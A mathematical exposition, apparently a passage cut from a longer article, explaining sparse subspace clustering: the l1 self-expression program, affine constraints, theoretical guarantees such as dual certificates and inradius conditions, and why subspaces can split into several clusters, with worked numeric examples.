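The program chooses the first. For $p_1$, the cheapest expression is $1.25\,p_4 - 0.75\,p_2$, with a cost of 2. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges $p_1$ with $p_2$ and $p_3$ with $p_4$, so the remaining solutions are $p_4 = 0.75\,p_3 + 0.35\,p_1$ and $p_2 = 1.25\,p_3 - 0.75\,p_1$. Together they give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.75 & 0 & 0.35 \\ -0.75 & 0 & 0.35 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.25 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 1.25 & 0 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 & 0 & 1.6 \\ 1.5 & 0 & 1.6 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.6 & 0 & 1.5 \\ 1.6 & 0 & 1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

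The graph has edges $p_1 - p_2 - p_3 - p_4 - p_1$, with weights of 1.5, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.6. (The optional step 3 would change the weights to 1.2, 1.47, 2 and 1.47 but keep the same edges.) The graph is a cycle because each point's expression uses the nearest direction on either side. The points lie at 0° ($p_1$), 37° ($p_4$), 53° ($p_3$) and 90° ($p_2$). Coefficients can be negative, so an expression can also use the opposite of a point. For example, $p_1$ lies between $p_4$ and $-p_2$ (at $-90°$), so its expression uses $p_4$ and $p_2$.

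We can embed the plane in four-dimensional space by adding two zeros to each point, and place a copy of the four points in the orthogonal plane: $q_1 = (0,0,1,0)$, $q_2 = (0,0,0,1)$, and so on. In any expression of $p_3$, the contributions of the $q$ points must cancel, because the last two coordinates of $p_3$ are zero. Nonzero weights on the $q$ points would only increase the objective, so the program sets them to zero. The matrix $W$ then has two $4 \times 4$ blocks and zeros elsewhere, and the graph consists of two separate cycles. Spectral clustering therefore labels every point correctly.

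A similarity based on distances or angles could not distinguish $p_2$ from $q_1$, because both are perpendicular to $p_1$ and equally far from it. The graph links $p_1$ to $p_2$ with a weight of 1.5 but does not link it to $q_1$, because $p_2$ helps to express $p_1$ and $q_1$ does not. The planes in this example are orthogonal, which is the easiest case.

### Affine subspaces

For affine subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal add the constraint that the weights of each expression sum to one:

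$$\sum_j c_{ji} = 1.$$

A point in a $d$-dimensional affine subspace is a combination of $d + 1$ other points from the same subspace, with weights that sum to one. This constraint on the weights has the same effect as appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every data point, because the last row of $x_i = Xc_i$ then becomes the constraint. It replaces the scaling in step 1 of the algorithm, because scaling a point would generally move it off its affine subspace.

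The lines $x = -1$ and $x = +1$ show why the constraint is necessary. Suppose each line has four points, at heights $-3$, $-1$, $1$ and $3$. Without the constraint, replacing a data point with its negative only changes the signs of some weights, which the similarity graph ignores. The negatives of the points on $x = -1$ all lie on $x = +1$, so the program effectively has eight points on a single line. It therefore expresses $(1, 3)$ as $-1$ times $(-1, -3)$, a weight with $\ell_1$ norm 1, whereas the weights in an expression using only the correct line have $\ell_1$ norm at least 2.

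The constraint rules out this solution because the single weight sums to $-1$. In any expression of a point on $x = +1$, it forces the weights on the other line to sum to zero. The interior points then use only their own line. For example, $(1, 1)$ is half of $(1, 3)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$, at a cost of 1, and using the other line would require a negative weight and push the cost above 1. The end points still go wrong. The cheapest expression of $(1, 3)$ is now

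$$(1, 1) + \tfrac13 (-1, 3) - \tfrac13 (-1, -3),$$

with a cost of 1.67, because the lines are parallel and a difference between two points on one line is a step along the other.

In *On Geometric Analysis of Affine Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Li, You and Vidal (2018) tested two parallel lines with four equally spaced points each, which is the same problem up to a change of coordinates. The solutions for the end points gave weight to points from the wrong line, but the clustering error was still zero. They attribute this to an unexpected property of the program. When the weights are non-negative and sum to one, their $\ell_1$ norm is always 1, so minimizing it no longer favors sparse solutions over dense ones. In their experiments, ADMM usually returned dense solutions for interior points, linking each one to all the others on its line. These correct links outweighed the false ones at the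 ends.

On real data, the constraint helps in some cases and makes little difference in others. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm with and without it on Hopkins 155, a collection of videos for testing how well methods separate moving objects. The constraint reduced the average clustering error from 5.48% to 1.95% for two motions and from 15.60% to 4.94% for three. It reduced the error from 34.83% to 7.87% on a 12-dimensional data set of wines, but only from 31.87% to 28.67% on 256-dimensional images of digits.

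Chong You and colleagues offer an explanation based on the dimension of the space. They prove that for affine subspaces in random position, the program with the constraint is subspace-preserving when the dimension is large enough for the subspaces to be affinely independent ($D \geq \sum_\ell d_\ell + n - 1$), and that without the constraint one extra dimension is enough. Consistent with this, the constraint had little effect in their tests on 500-dimensional features of digits and on 1,024-pixel photographs of objects. When they reduced the photographs to between $2 \times 2$ and $16 \times 16$ pixels, the constraint had more effect at the lower resolutions.

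However, the number of dimensions does not explain the results on Hopkins 155. Without the constraint, three motions of dimension 3 need only 12 dimensions. The three-motion videos have at least 30, yet the constraint consistently reduced the error there too. Chong You and colleagues suggest that the motions are not separated enough. Subspaces in real data may not be in random position, so a large $D$ alone is not a reason to drop the constraint. A practical reason to drop it is that solvers can then handle more points. In 2020, they could handle about 10,000 points with the constraint and a million without it.

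### The number of clusters

Step 5 requires the number of clusters $n$. In principle, $n$ equals the number of zero eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, provided that $C$ is subspace-preserving and the points of each subspace form one connected component. For the two copies of the four-point example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0.97, 0.97, 1.03, 1.03, 2 and 2. The two zeros correctly indicate two clusters.

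With noisy data, false edges usually join the components, so the number of clusters can only be estimated from the largest gap between eigenvalues. If noise adds an edge of weight 0.1 between each $p$ point and its copy, the smallest eigenvalues become 0, 0.06 and 0.94. The largest gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, so the estimate is two clusters. If the false edges have weight 1, the four smallest eigenvalues are 0, 0.49, 0.73 and 0.78. The largest gap between these comes after the first, so the estimate falls to one cluster.

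Spectral clustering still labels all eight points correctly if the user specifies two clusters, because the second eigenvector is positive on one plane and negative on the other. The labels can therefore be correct even when noise makes the estimate of $n$ wrong. Elhamifar and Vidal call this estimate "often unreliable" with noisy data, and in their experiments on videos and faces they gave every algorithm the true number of clusters.

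## When sparse self-expression picks points from the right subspace

In most data the subspaces are closer together than the orthogonal planes of the four-point example, and writing a point as a combination of points from the wrong subspace may give coefficients with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm than using points from the right one. The theorems below assume noise-free data and give conditions under which the $\ell_1$ program still returns a subspace-preserving coefficient matrix. They cover only the choice of points, so the final labels can still be wrong if the points of one subspace do not form a connected graph.

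### Independent subspaces

Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the program always succeeds when the subspaces are independent. The angles between the subspaces can be arbitrarily small, and the points can have any distribution as long as they span their subspace. More exactly, as Li and colleagues state, the points must still span the subspace after we remove the one we want to express. For example, if ten points in a plane lie on one line through the origin and an eleventh lies off it, the eleventh cannot be written as a combination of the other points.

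Suppose the optimal expression of $x_i$ is $x_i = a + b$, where $a$ combines points from the right subspace and $b$ combines points from the others. Then $b = x_i - a$ lies in both the right subspace and the joint span of the others. Because the subspaces are independent, these two spaces share only the origin, so $b = 0$. If any outside weight were nonzero, setting all the outside weights to zero would leave a valid expression with a lower objective value, contradicting optimality.

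This argument requires only that removing nonzero weights lowers the cost, so it also works for a squared penalty and for any $\ell_q$ norm with finite $q$. Sparsity is therefore not needed to find the right points when the subspaces are independent. The squared penalty failed on the three lines in a plane because those lines are not independent.

If the weights must sum to one, the theorem also holds for affinely independent subspaces. Li and colleagues show that a much weaker condition is enough for points in the interior of their group. Such a point $x_i$ is a weighted average of other points in its group, so the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the lowest possible value. Any other optimal solution must therefore also be a weighted average, and the program can select points from other groups only if $x_i$ is a weighted average that includes them.

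### Disjoint subspaces

When there are too many subspaces for independence, points from several of them can combine to express a point in another. The joint span of the others then overlaps $S_\ell$, even if no single one of them does. For a vector $x$ in this overlap, let $\mathrm{in}(x)$ be the lowest $\ell_1$ cost of expressing $x$ through the data points in $S_\ell$, and let $\mathrm{out}(x)$ be the lowest cost of expressing it through all the other data points. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that the program finds a subspace-preserving expression for every nonzero vector in $S_\ell$ if and only if

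$$\mathrm{in}(x) < \mathrm{out}(x) \quad \text{for every nonzero } x \text{ in the overlap.}$$

To prove that the condition is sufficient, we split the expression of a vector with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm into $a + b$ as before. If $b$ is nonzero, it must lie in the overlap, so we can replace its outside points with points from $S_\ell$ and lower the norm, which is a contradiction. The condition is also necessary, because if $\mathrm{out}(x) \le \mathrm{in}(x)$ for some $x$, then no expression of $x$ from inside has a smaller norm than the best one from outside.

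Clustering requires less than this, since the program only has to express the data points, not every vector in the subspace. *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* (2019) distinguishes "instance" conditions, which cover one given vector, from "universal" conditions, which cover every vector in the subspace. A data set can violate the universal condition and still give a perfect coefficient matrix if none of its points lies in a bad direction.

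### Three lines in a plane

Take three lines through the origin of a plane, at angles of $0$, $\theta$ and $-\theta$ to the horizontal axis, with $\theta$ below 90°. We want to express the point $(1, 0)$. If its own line has another point of unit length, such as $(-1, 0)$, the cost is 1. The other two lines have the unit points $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and $(\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$, whose sum is $(2\cos\theta, 0)$. Each needs a weight of $1/(2\cos\theta)$, so the cost from outside is

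$$\frac{1}{\cos\theta}.$$

This is greater than 1 for every $\theta$ in the range, so the program uses the point on the right line. But the margin can be very small, since the value is 1.15 at 30° and only 1.02 at 10°.

Now suppose that the only other point on the horizontal line is $(0.5, 0)$. The $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients using only that line rises to 2, so the program selects points from the wrong lines whenever $1/\cos\theta < 2$, or $\theta$ is below 60°. It fails because the available point is too short, even though the lines and their angles haven't changed. Scaling every point to unit length, the first step of the algorithm, restores the correct answer.

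### Two growing polytopes

Let $P$ be the convex hull of a set of data points and their negatives, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. $P$ is a polytope, a general term for shapes such as polygons and polyhedra. The smallest $\ell_1$ norm of coefficients that express $x$ as a linear combination of the data points is the factor by which we must scale $P$ for its surface to reach $x$.

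Elhamifar and Vidal's condition then compares two polytopes, an inside one built from the points in $S_\ell$ and an outside one built from all the other points. The program succeeds if, for every nonzero $x$ in the overlap, the inside polytope reaches $x$ at a smaller scaling factor than the outside one. In the three-line example, the inside polytope is the segment from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, which already contains $(1, 0)$. The outside polytope is a rectangle with corners $(\pm\cos\theta, \pm\sin\theta)$. It crosses the horizontal axis at $\cos\theta$, so it must grow by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$ to reach $(1, 0)$. With the short point, the inside segment ends at 0.5 and must double.

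The outside polytope can reach $x$ first either because the other subspaces lie close to $x$, so that their polytope extends far in its direction, or because the points within $S_\ell$ are poorly spread, so that the inside polytope is thin in that direction. Scaling the points to unit length does not fix the poor spread when $S_\ell$ has more than one dimension.

Soltanolkotabi and Candès describe a plane in which all the points cluster around one line, except for a single point perpendicular to it. For example, let the plane be $z = 0$, with unit points at $-10°$, $0°$ and $10°$ to the $x$-axis, and let the perpendicular point be $(0, 1, 0)$. Expressing it through the other three means scaling up the small difference between two nearly parallel vectors, so the absolute values of the weights sum to $1/\sin 10° = 5.76$. Suppose the data also include three lines outside the plane, each at 45°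 to the perpendicular point and evenly spaced around it. A unit point from each line, with a weight of 0.47, gives the same vector with a sum of only 1.41. The program minimizes this sum, so it links the perpendicular point to three wrong lines. Minimizing the number of nonzero weights would give the right answer here, because two points from the plane are enough.

Elhamifar and Vidal's theorem does not cover all subspaces that share only the origin. The plane and the three lines share only the origin, and the program still picks the wrong points. *Greedy Subspace Clustering* (Park, Caramanis and Sanghavi, 2014) overstates the theorem by summarising it as a guarantee for all such subspaces.

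### A condition on angles and singular values

The comparison of $\mathrm{in}(x)$ with $\mathrm{out}(x)$ is exact, but it does not show how the result depends on the angles between subspaces or the spread of the points. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore bound each side to get a simpler sufficient condition. Assume all points have unit length, let $d$ be the dimension of $S_\ell$, and let $\theta$ be the smallest principal angle between $S_\ell$ and any other subspace.

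For the inside cost, choose $d$ linearly independent data points in $S_\ell$ and put them in the columns of a matrix. Let $\sigma$ be its smallest nonzero singular value, which is 1 if the points are perpendicular and close to 0 if they are almost dependent. The weights that express $x$ through these points form a vector of length at most $\|x\|/\sigma$, and the absolute values of $d$ numbers sum to at most $\sqrt d$ times their length. For the outside cost, the inner product of $x$ with any outside point is at most $\|x\|\cos\theta$. A combination with cost $\kappa$ then has an inner product with $x$ of at most $\kappa\|x\|\cos\theta$, but if the combination equals $x$, this inner product is $\|x\|^2$. Hence

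$$\mathrm{in}(x) \le \frac{\sqrt d\,\|x\|}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{out}(x) \ge \frac{\|x\|}{\cos\theta}.$$

The inside cost is certain to be lower if

$$\sigma > \sqrt d\,\cos\theta,$$

where we may use the choice of $d$ points with the largest $\sigma$.

This condition is very demanding. Since $\sigma$ is at most 1, it requires $\cos\theta < 1/\sqrt d$, so $\theta$ must exceed 60° for subspaces of dimension 4 and 70° for dimension 9.

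Elhamifar and Vidal's own experiment shows that the algorithm can work well even when their sufficient condition does not hold. They generated three disjoint 4-dimensional subspaces of a 50-dimensional space, each inside the joint span of the other two, so that points from the other subspaces could always express a given point. They varied the smallest angle between the first and second subspaces, and between the second and third, from 6° to 60°. They also varied the number of random points per subspace from 5 to 128, and averaged the results over 100 trials for each combination. When both the angle and the number of points were large enough, the algorithm gave weight only to points from the right subspace, and the clustering error was zero. The sufficient condition did not hold at any angle they tested, including 60°.

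When the angle or the number of points was small, both errors were large. At small angles, adding points slightly reduced the share of weight on wrong subspaces but increased the clustering error. Elhamifar and Vidal attribute this to the growing number of false edges, which make spectral clustering harder.

The condition also fails on the Hopkins 155 videos, where the measured smallest angle between two motions is always below 10°. But two subspaces are disjoint exactly when they are independent, so if the two motions in a video share only the origin, the first theorem applies to noiseless data however small the angle is.

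### Dual directions and the inradius

If two subspaces share a direction, $\theta$ is zero and the condition on singular values can never hold. Soltanolkotabi and Candès found a condition that can still hold in this case. They compare the outside points with only one direction for each data point, rather than comparing every direction in one subspace with every direction in another.

To find the direction for $x_i$, solve a second optimisation problem, the dual of the $\ell_1$ program within the subspace:

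$$\max_{w \in S_\ell} \; \langle x_i, w \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\langle x_j, w \rangle| \le 1 \;\text{ for every other data point } x_j \text{ in } S_\ell.$$

The solution $w$ is the dual point of $x_i$ (the shortest solution, if there are several), and $v_i = w/\|w\|$ is its dual direction. By linear programming duality, the maximum equals the smallest $\ell_1$ norm of coefficients that express $x_i$ using the other points in its subspace.

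In the four-point example, the dual point of $p_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ is $w = (0.5, 1)$. Its inner product is 1 with both $p_4$ and $p_2$, the two points used to express $p_3$, and 0.5 with the unused $p_1$. Its inner product with $p_3$ itself is 1.1, which matches the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients in the earlier table. The ray through $p_3$ crosses the polytope's edge between $p_4$ and $p_2$, and $w$ is perpendicular to that edge.

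The dual point shows which outside points are harmless. Suppose that every outside point has an inner product with $w$ of at most $m$ in absolute value, where $m < 1$. Take any expression of $x_i$, with weights $z_j$ on both inside and outside points, and form its inner product with $w$:

$$\mathrm{in}(x_i) = \sum_j z_j \langle x_j, w \rangle \;\le\; \sum_{\text{inside}} |z_j| + m \sum_{\text{outside}} |z_j|.$$

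The $\ell_1$ norm of the expression is the sum of all $|z_j|$, so it exceeds $\mathrm{in}(x_i)$ by at least $(1 - m)$ times the weight on outside points. Every expression that uses an outside point therefore has a larger norm than the best one that uses only inside points. A vector $w$ that guarantees this is called a dual certificate.

For $p_3$, $w$ has length 1.12, so an outside unit point is harmless if its inner product with the dual direction $(0.45, 0.89)$ is below $1/1.12 = 0.89$ in absolute value. This means the point must be more than 27° from the line along that direction, but it can be arbitrarily close to the plane elsewhere.

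To turn this into a condition on the spread of the points, Soltanolkotabi and Candès bound the length of $w$ using the inradius. Let $P_{-i}$ be the polytope built from the points in $S_\ell$ other than $x_i$. Its inradius $r(P_{-i})$ is the radius of the largest ball around the origin, within $S_\ell$, that fits inside it. The length of $w$ is never more than $1/r(P_{-i})$. The subspace incoherence $\mu_\ell$ is the largest absolute inner product between a dual direction of $S_\ell$ and a data point from any other subspace. The program is then subspace-preserving for all the points in $S_\ell$ if

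$$\mu_\ell < \min_i \, r(P_{-i}).$$

The inradius is large if the points cover all directions of the subspace evenly. For points of unit length, it is the cosine of the covering radius, which is the smallest angle such that every direction in the subspace is within that angle of a data point or its negative. *Basis Pursuit and Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Subspace-preserving Recovery* uses the covering radius instead of the inradius. In the plane with points at $-10°$, $0°$ and $10°$, the worst-covered direction is 80° from the nearest point or its negative, so the inradius is only $\cos 80° \approx 0.17$. Six points at intervals of 30° have an inradius of 0.87 even after we remove one of them.

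The inradius bound is less precise than the certificate. When we remove $p_3$ from the four-point example, the inradius is 0.71, so outside points must be 45° from $p_3$'s dual direction, whereas the certificate requires only 27°. Removing $p_1$ instead gives an inradius of 0.45. The theorem uses the smallest inradius for every point, which raises the requirement for $p_3$ to 63°. Li and colleagues avoid this increase by stating the condition separately for each point.

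The incoherence condition on dual directions holds whenever Elhamifar and Vidal's condition on singular values does, and in many other cases. In effect, their condition confines the projections of outside points onto $S_\ell$ to a ball, while the condition on dual directions allows them anywhere in a polytope containing that ball. In a plane the two regions look similar, but in high dimensions the ball fills only a tiny part of the polytope. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) still uses the result and restates the incoherence condition unchanged.

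### Random points on fixed subspaces

Incoherence and inradius depend on the exact positions of the points. To replace them with simpler quantities, Soltanolkotabi and Candès use a semi-random model, in which the subspaces are fixed and the points on each are uniformly random unit vectors. Suppose there are $n$ subspaces of dimension $d$ with $\rho d + 1$ points each, so that $\rho$ is essentially the sampling density, and let $N$ be the total number of points. The program is subspace-preserving with high probability if every pair of subspaces satisfies

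$$\frac{\mathrm{aff}(S_k, S_\ell)}{\sqrt d} < \frac{c(\rho)\sqrt{\log\rho}}{4\sqrt2\,(2\log N + t)}.$$

The left side is the normalised affinity. On the right, $c(\rho)$ is positive for every $\rho > 1$ and equals $1/\sqrt8$ once $\rho$ is large enough. A larger $t$ makes the condition stricter and raises the probability of success.

The formula comes from estimating both sides of the deterministic condition. The inradius of a random polytope is at least about $c(\rho)\sqrt{\log\rho/(2d)}$, which shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows. The inner product between a random outside point and a random dual direction shrinks too, and the two effects largely cancel. The bound on the normalised affinity therefore depends on $d$ only through $\log N$.

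More points per dimension raise the inradius, but only through $\sqrt{\log\rho}$. They also increase $N$, and each new point is another possible match for a dual direction in a different subspace. For very dense samples, the bound becomes stricter as points are added.

The condition can hold for subspaces that intersect because it uses affinity rather than the smallest angle. Two $d$-dimensional subspaces that share $s$ dimensions have a normalised affinity of at least $\sqrt{s/d}$, which is small if $s$ is a small part of $d$. But the constants in the theorem are so conservative that this hardly matters for data sets of ordinary size. For two 10-dimensional subspaces with 200 points each, the bound on affinity is about 0.01, while sharing a single direction gives an affinity of at least 0.32. With these constants, the subspaces would need more than 40,000 dimensions for the theorem to apply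 when they share even one.

The algorithm does far better in simulations. Soltanolkotabi and Candès generated pairs of 10-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space, again with 200 points on each. The coefficient matrix was subspace-preserving when the subspaces shared up to three dimensions, and the clustering error was close to zero when they shared up to six. Another test used three 20-dimensional subspaces in a space of only 40 dimensions. With a sampling density of 3.25, the algorithm clustered every point correctly at a normalised affinity of 0.9.

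If the subspaces are random as well as the points, the corresponding theorem requires

$$d < \frac{c(\rho)^2\log\rho}{12\log N}\,D.$$

The permitted dimension thus grows almost in proportion to the dimension $D$ of the whole space, whereas Elhamifar and Vidal's condition would allow it to grow only like $\sqrt D$. The constants are again pessimistic. Even a looser version of the theorem, with a lower probability of success, limits $d$ to at most $D/48$, or about one dimension in a space of 50. In simulations with ten random subspaces in 50 dimensions, the program still chose the right points for subspace dimensions of 7 to 10. The theorems are more useful for showing which properties of the data matter than for predicting whether the algorithm will work on a given data set.

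### Points on an intersection

These results allow subspaces to intersect, but Park and colleagues note that when points are random within their subspaces, the probability that any of them lies exactly on an intersection is zero. The semi-random theorem therefore covers points near an intersection but gives no useful guarantee for points on it.

Suppose that two planes meet in a line and that one data point $x$ lies on this line. In any expression of $x$, the contribution from each plane must also lie on the line, so the program uses whichever plane can express $x$ with the smaller $\ell_1$ norm of coefficients. That is usually the plane whose points are closer to $x$. If one plane has points at 10° on either side of $x$ and the other has points at 30°, the norms are 1.02 and 1.15, so the program uses the first plane.

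The points next to $x$ cause more trouble. Since $x$ belongs to both planes, its neighbours in each will use it in their sparse expressions, and the graph will connect the two planes through $x$. Spectral clustering can usually separate the planes despite one such connection, but many points on the intersection would greatly increase the total weight of the edges it must cut.

### Checking the conditions without labels

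A user cannot check any of the main conditions on unlabelled data. To check the independence theorem's condition, the user must know the dimension of each true subspace, and for the other theorems, which points lie in each subspace. Someone with this information could run the program and look for nonzero weights between points in different subspaces.

Even with labels, some of the conditions are hard to compute. Finding the best $\sigma$ by brute force for 200 points in a 10-dimensional subspace would require examining about 22 quadrillion sets of ten points. Soltanolkotabi and Candès state that checking this condition is NP-hard in general, as is checking their own inradius condition. The dual certificate is much easier to compute because it takes only one linear program per point.

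The algorithm's output gives limited evidence of whether it picked points from the right subspaces. A connected component of the similarity graph may contain points from two subspaces or only some of the points from one. Comparing ranks gives a little more information. If the ranks of the clusters add up to the rank of the whole data matrix, the clusters' spans are independent, and the first theorem applies to the subspaces the algorithm found. A single cluster containing all the data also passes this check, so the check is informative only if every cluster has low rank.

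## When one subspace breaks into several clusters

A subspace-preserving coefficient matrix never links points from different subspaces, but it may link too few points within each subspace. Wang, Wang and Singh (2016), in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, point out that a graph with no edges meets the definition, as does one that links the points of each subspace only in separate pairs. The $\ell_1$ program solves for each point separately and minimizes the total absolute weight on the other points, typically using only $d$ of them in a $d$-dimensional subspace. It does not require the links within a subspace to form a connected graph. If they leave the points of a subspace in disconnected pieces, spectral clustering may put the pieces in different clusters, which is called over-segmentation.

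Separate pairs arise easily. If the data contain a unit vector and an exact copy of it, or its negative, each is represented by the other, because this gives the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, 1. Points in other directions get no weight. Abdolali, Gillis and Rahmati (2018), in *Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs*, name near-duplicates as one reason the algorithm tends to over-segment.

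### Two and three dimensions

*Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Nasihatkon and Hartley, 2011) excludes such coincidences by assuming general position, which means that no $d$ points of a $d$-dimensional subspace lie in a smaller subspace and no $d + 1$ lie on a common hyperplane. The paper proves that, for noise-free points in general position, the graph within a subspace is always connected if $d$ is 2 or 3.

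The points in a plane cannot split into separate components. Consider only the directions of the points, and add the negative of every point. Each point then has one neighbour on its left and one on its right. There are finitely many points, so if we keep stepping to the left neighbour, we must eventually return to a point we have visited, which requires going all the way round the circle. The steps of a second component would also go round the circle, so they would overlap with the steps of the first. Nasihatkon and Hartley show that two points are linked whenever the cones spanned by their neighbours overlap, so the two components would be connected.

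In three dimensions, each point lies inside a triangle of its neighbours on a sphere. The triangles of one component may leave holes, but every hole is a convex polygon because its angles are all below 180°. A second component would have to fit inside one hole. Its outermost point would then have to lie strictly inside a triangle of other points from the same component, which is impossible.

In four dimensions, a hole can be ring-shaped. A component that runs all the way around the ring has no outermost point, so the argument fails.

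### Two circles in four dimensions

Nasihatkon and Hartley confirm with a counterexample that connectivity can fail from dimension 4. Abdolali and colleagues use a similar example with simple coordinates. Half of the points lie near a circle in the first two coordinates and half near a circle in the last two:

$$(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \pm\delta, \pm\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad (\pm\delta, \pm\delta, \cos\theta, \sin\theta),$$

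with $\delta = 0.1$, steps of 18° in $\theta$, and every combination of signs. The small offsets matter, because with $\delta = 0$ each circle would simply be a two-dimensional subspace of its own. With them, the points near either circle span all four dimensions.

To see why each circle expresses itself, keep only one point from each pair of opposites, and take $x = (1, 0, 0.1, 0.1)$. Its neighbours along the circle are $a_\pm = (0.951, \pm 0.309, 0.1, 0.1)$. Two other points, $b = (1, 0, -0.1, 0.1)$ and $c = (1, 0, 0.1, -0.1)$, differ from $x$ only in the sign of one offset. The program's solution is

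$$x = 0.5\,(a_+ + a_-) + 0.024\,(b + c),$$

at a cost of 1.05. The average of $a_+$ and $a_-$ has the right offsets but falls slightly short in the first coordinate. Adding a little of $b + c$ corrects this because their offsets cancel.

The vector $w = (1, 0, 0.245, 0.245)$ is a dual certificate for this solution. Its inner product is 1 with each of the four points used and smaller in absolute value with all the others. For points near the other circle it is never above 0.45, so any expression that uses them has a larger $\ell_1$ norm. By symmetry, points near the other circle are also expressed using only each other, and the graph of this single subspace has two components.

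One subspace can break into several clusters even when its points are in general position. The four weights are all nonzero and the inequalities for the unused points are strict, so moving every point by a tiny random amount leaves the links unchanged.

Abdolali and colleagues placed two such subspaces at right angles in an eight-dimensional space, with 160 points in each. The standard algorithm produced a graph with four components, one for each circle, and a clustering error of 25%. This is the error we get if three circles end up in one cluster and the fourth in the other. (Their formulas include every point together with its negative. An exact solver would have linked only these pairs, so the four components probably come from a solver that stopped short of the optimum.)

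### Edges that are too light

Even when the points of one subspace form a connected graph, clustering can split them if some of the edges are very light. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (Ackermann, Yang and Rosenhahn, 2016) studies points of one subspace that fall into two clumps. The edge between the clumps was as heavy as the edges inside them when the clumps were 2° apart, but its weight was almost negligible at 20°.

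We can reproduce this with the noise-free program, using unit vectors in a plane at 0°, 2° and 4°, and three more at 24°, 26° and 28°. The vector at 4° lies between a neighbour 2° away and one 20° away, and the program expresses it as a combination of the two with weights of 0.91 and 0.09. When we add the weights in both directions, the edge across the gap weighs 0.19, and the edges next to it weigh 1.41. The only other link between the clumps joins the vectors at 0° and 28°, with a weight of 0.16.

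Without false edges, these light edges would be enough to keep the plane in one cluster, because the number of zero eigenvalues depends only on which points are connected. But noise usually adds false edges between subspaces. If the false edges between this plane and another subspace have a total weight above 0.35, cutting the plane in two may remove less edge weight than separating it from the other subspace. Spectral clustering with the correct number of clusters would then split one group and merge two others. Abdolali and colleagues saw this on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3, where a fast variant of the algorithm split the digit 1 and put 2 and 3 together.

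Ackermann and colleagues overstate the preference for nearby points when they claim that the $d$ closest points always give the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. In the earlier example with four points in a plane, the smallest-norm expression of $p_1$ uses the points nearest to and farthest from $p_1$. Their remedy, selective pursuit, starts with the points the program selected and adds others close to their span. This adds links within a subspace, but the user has to set a threshold for "close", and points from a nearby subspace may meet it too.

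### Anchor points

Abdolali and colleagues' own remedy, SR-SSC (scalable and robust sparse subspace clustering), allows nonzero weights only on a small set of data points called anchors. With 50 anchors, the graph for the 320 points near the four circles had two components, and the clustering error was zero. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all the points in one group. Repeatedly take the group with the largest total squared distance from its mean, project it onto a random direction, and split it into two parts of similar size, preferably at a gap. Stop at $k$ groups and take the point nearest each group's mean as an anchor.
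2. Solve the $\ell_1$ program, with an allowance for noise, for every data point, using only the anchors.
3. Repeat with other random splits to get several graphs on the same points.
4. Find the bottom $n$ eigenvectors of $\sum_i L_i - \alpha \sum_i U_i U_i^\top$, where $L_i$ is the normalised Laplacian of graph $i$ and the columns of $U_i$ are its own bottom eigenvectors. Run K-means on the rows.

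The term with $\alpha$ favours groupings that many of the graphs share. Setting $\alpha$ to zero, which leaves only the sum of the Laplacians, clearly reduced accuracy.

Anchors reconnect the circles because most of a point's close neighbours are no longer available. The program has to combine more distant points, whose offsets may not match, and the correction that adds least to the objective can be a small weight on a point from the other circle. Near-duplicates also cause less trouble, since two of them are rarely both chosen as anchors.

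The drawback is that the user has to choose the number of anchors without knowing the subspaces' dimensions. Each subspace of dimension $d$ needs at least $d + 1$ anchors, but with too many, subspaces break into several clusters again. Using several sets of anchors makes the choice matter less. In a test with 3,000 noisy points from three close 10-dimensional subspaces, a single set of 1,000 anchors gave a clustering error above 30%, while nine smaller sets with the same total gave less than 1%.

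Abdolali and colleagues do not prove that SR-SSC works, and their results on real data are mixed. On the digits 0 to 3, its error was 1.9%, compared with 37% for two other fast variants, one of which used elastic-net regularisation (an $\ell_1$ penalty mixed with a squared one). On the digits 2, 3 and 5, however, its error was 12%, compared with 3% and 4% for the same two variants.

### Penalising the number of points in use

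Elhamifar and Vidal propose adding a term to the program that encourages different points to share the same few neighbours:

$$\min_C \; \|C\|_1 + \lambda \sum_j \|C_{j\cdot}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X = XC, \;\; c_{ii} = 0.$$

Row $j$ of $C$, written $C_{j\cdot}$, contains point $j$'s weights in the expressions of all the other points. The new term is a convex substitute for the number of nonzero rows. If points near both circles use the same few neighbours, their graph is connected.

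For noise-free independent subspaces, this penalty cannot create false links, by the same argument as for the $\ell_1$ norm alone. When the subspaces are not independent, too large a $\lambda$ can join them. For example, the data may lie on three lines in a plane, along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A subspace-preserving matrix has to use at least two points on each line, six in total, because no point can express itself. A matrix that mixes lines can use just three points, one from each line.

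The convex penalty has the same effect. With 100 copies of a unit vector on each line and $\lambda = 10$, every subspace-preserving matrix has an objective of at least 600. Writing the points on the diagonal line as combinations of points on the other two lines, with the weights spread evenly, lowers the objective to 587. The penalty also makes the computation harder, because the program no longer splits into a separate problem for each point.

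### Merging fragments by their span

Another remedy leaves the program unchanged and corrects its output. Elhamifar and Vidal mention the idea briefly, and Wang and colleagues analyse it. For noise-free data, the method computes the span of each connected component and merges all components with the same span. The points near each of the two circles span the same four-dimensional space, so the method merges them into one cluster.

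Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting labels are exactly right if the matrix is subspace-preserving, no two subspaces are identical, and any $d$ or fewer points from the same $d$-dimensional subspace are linearly independent. Under the last condition, a point cannot be a combination of fewer than $d$ others from its subspace. Every component therefore contains $d$ linearly independent points, which span the subspace. The procedure does not need the number of clusters as input.

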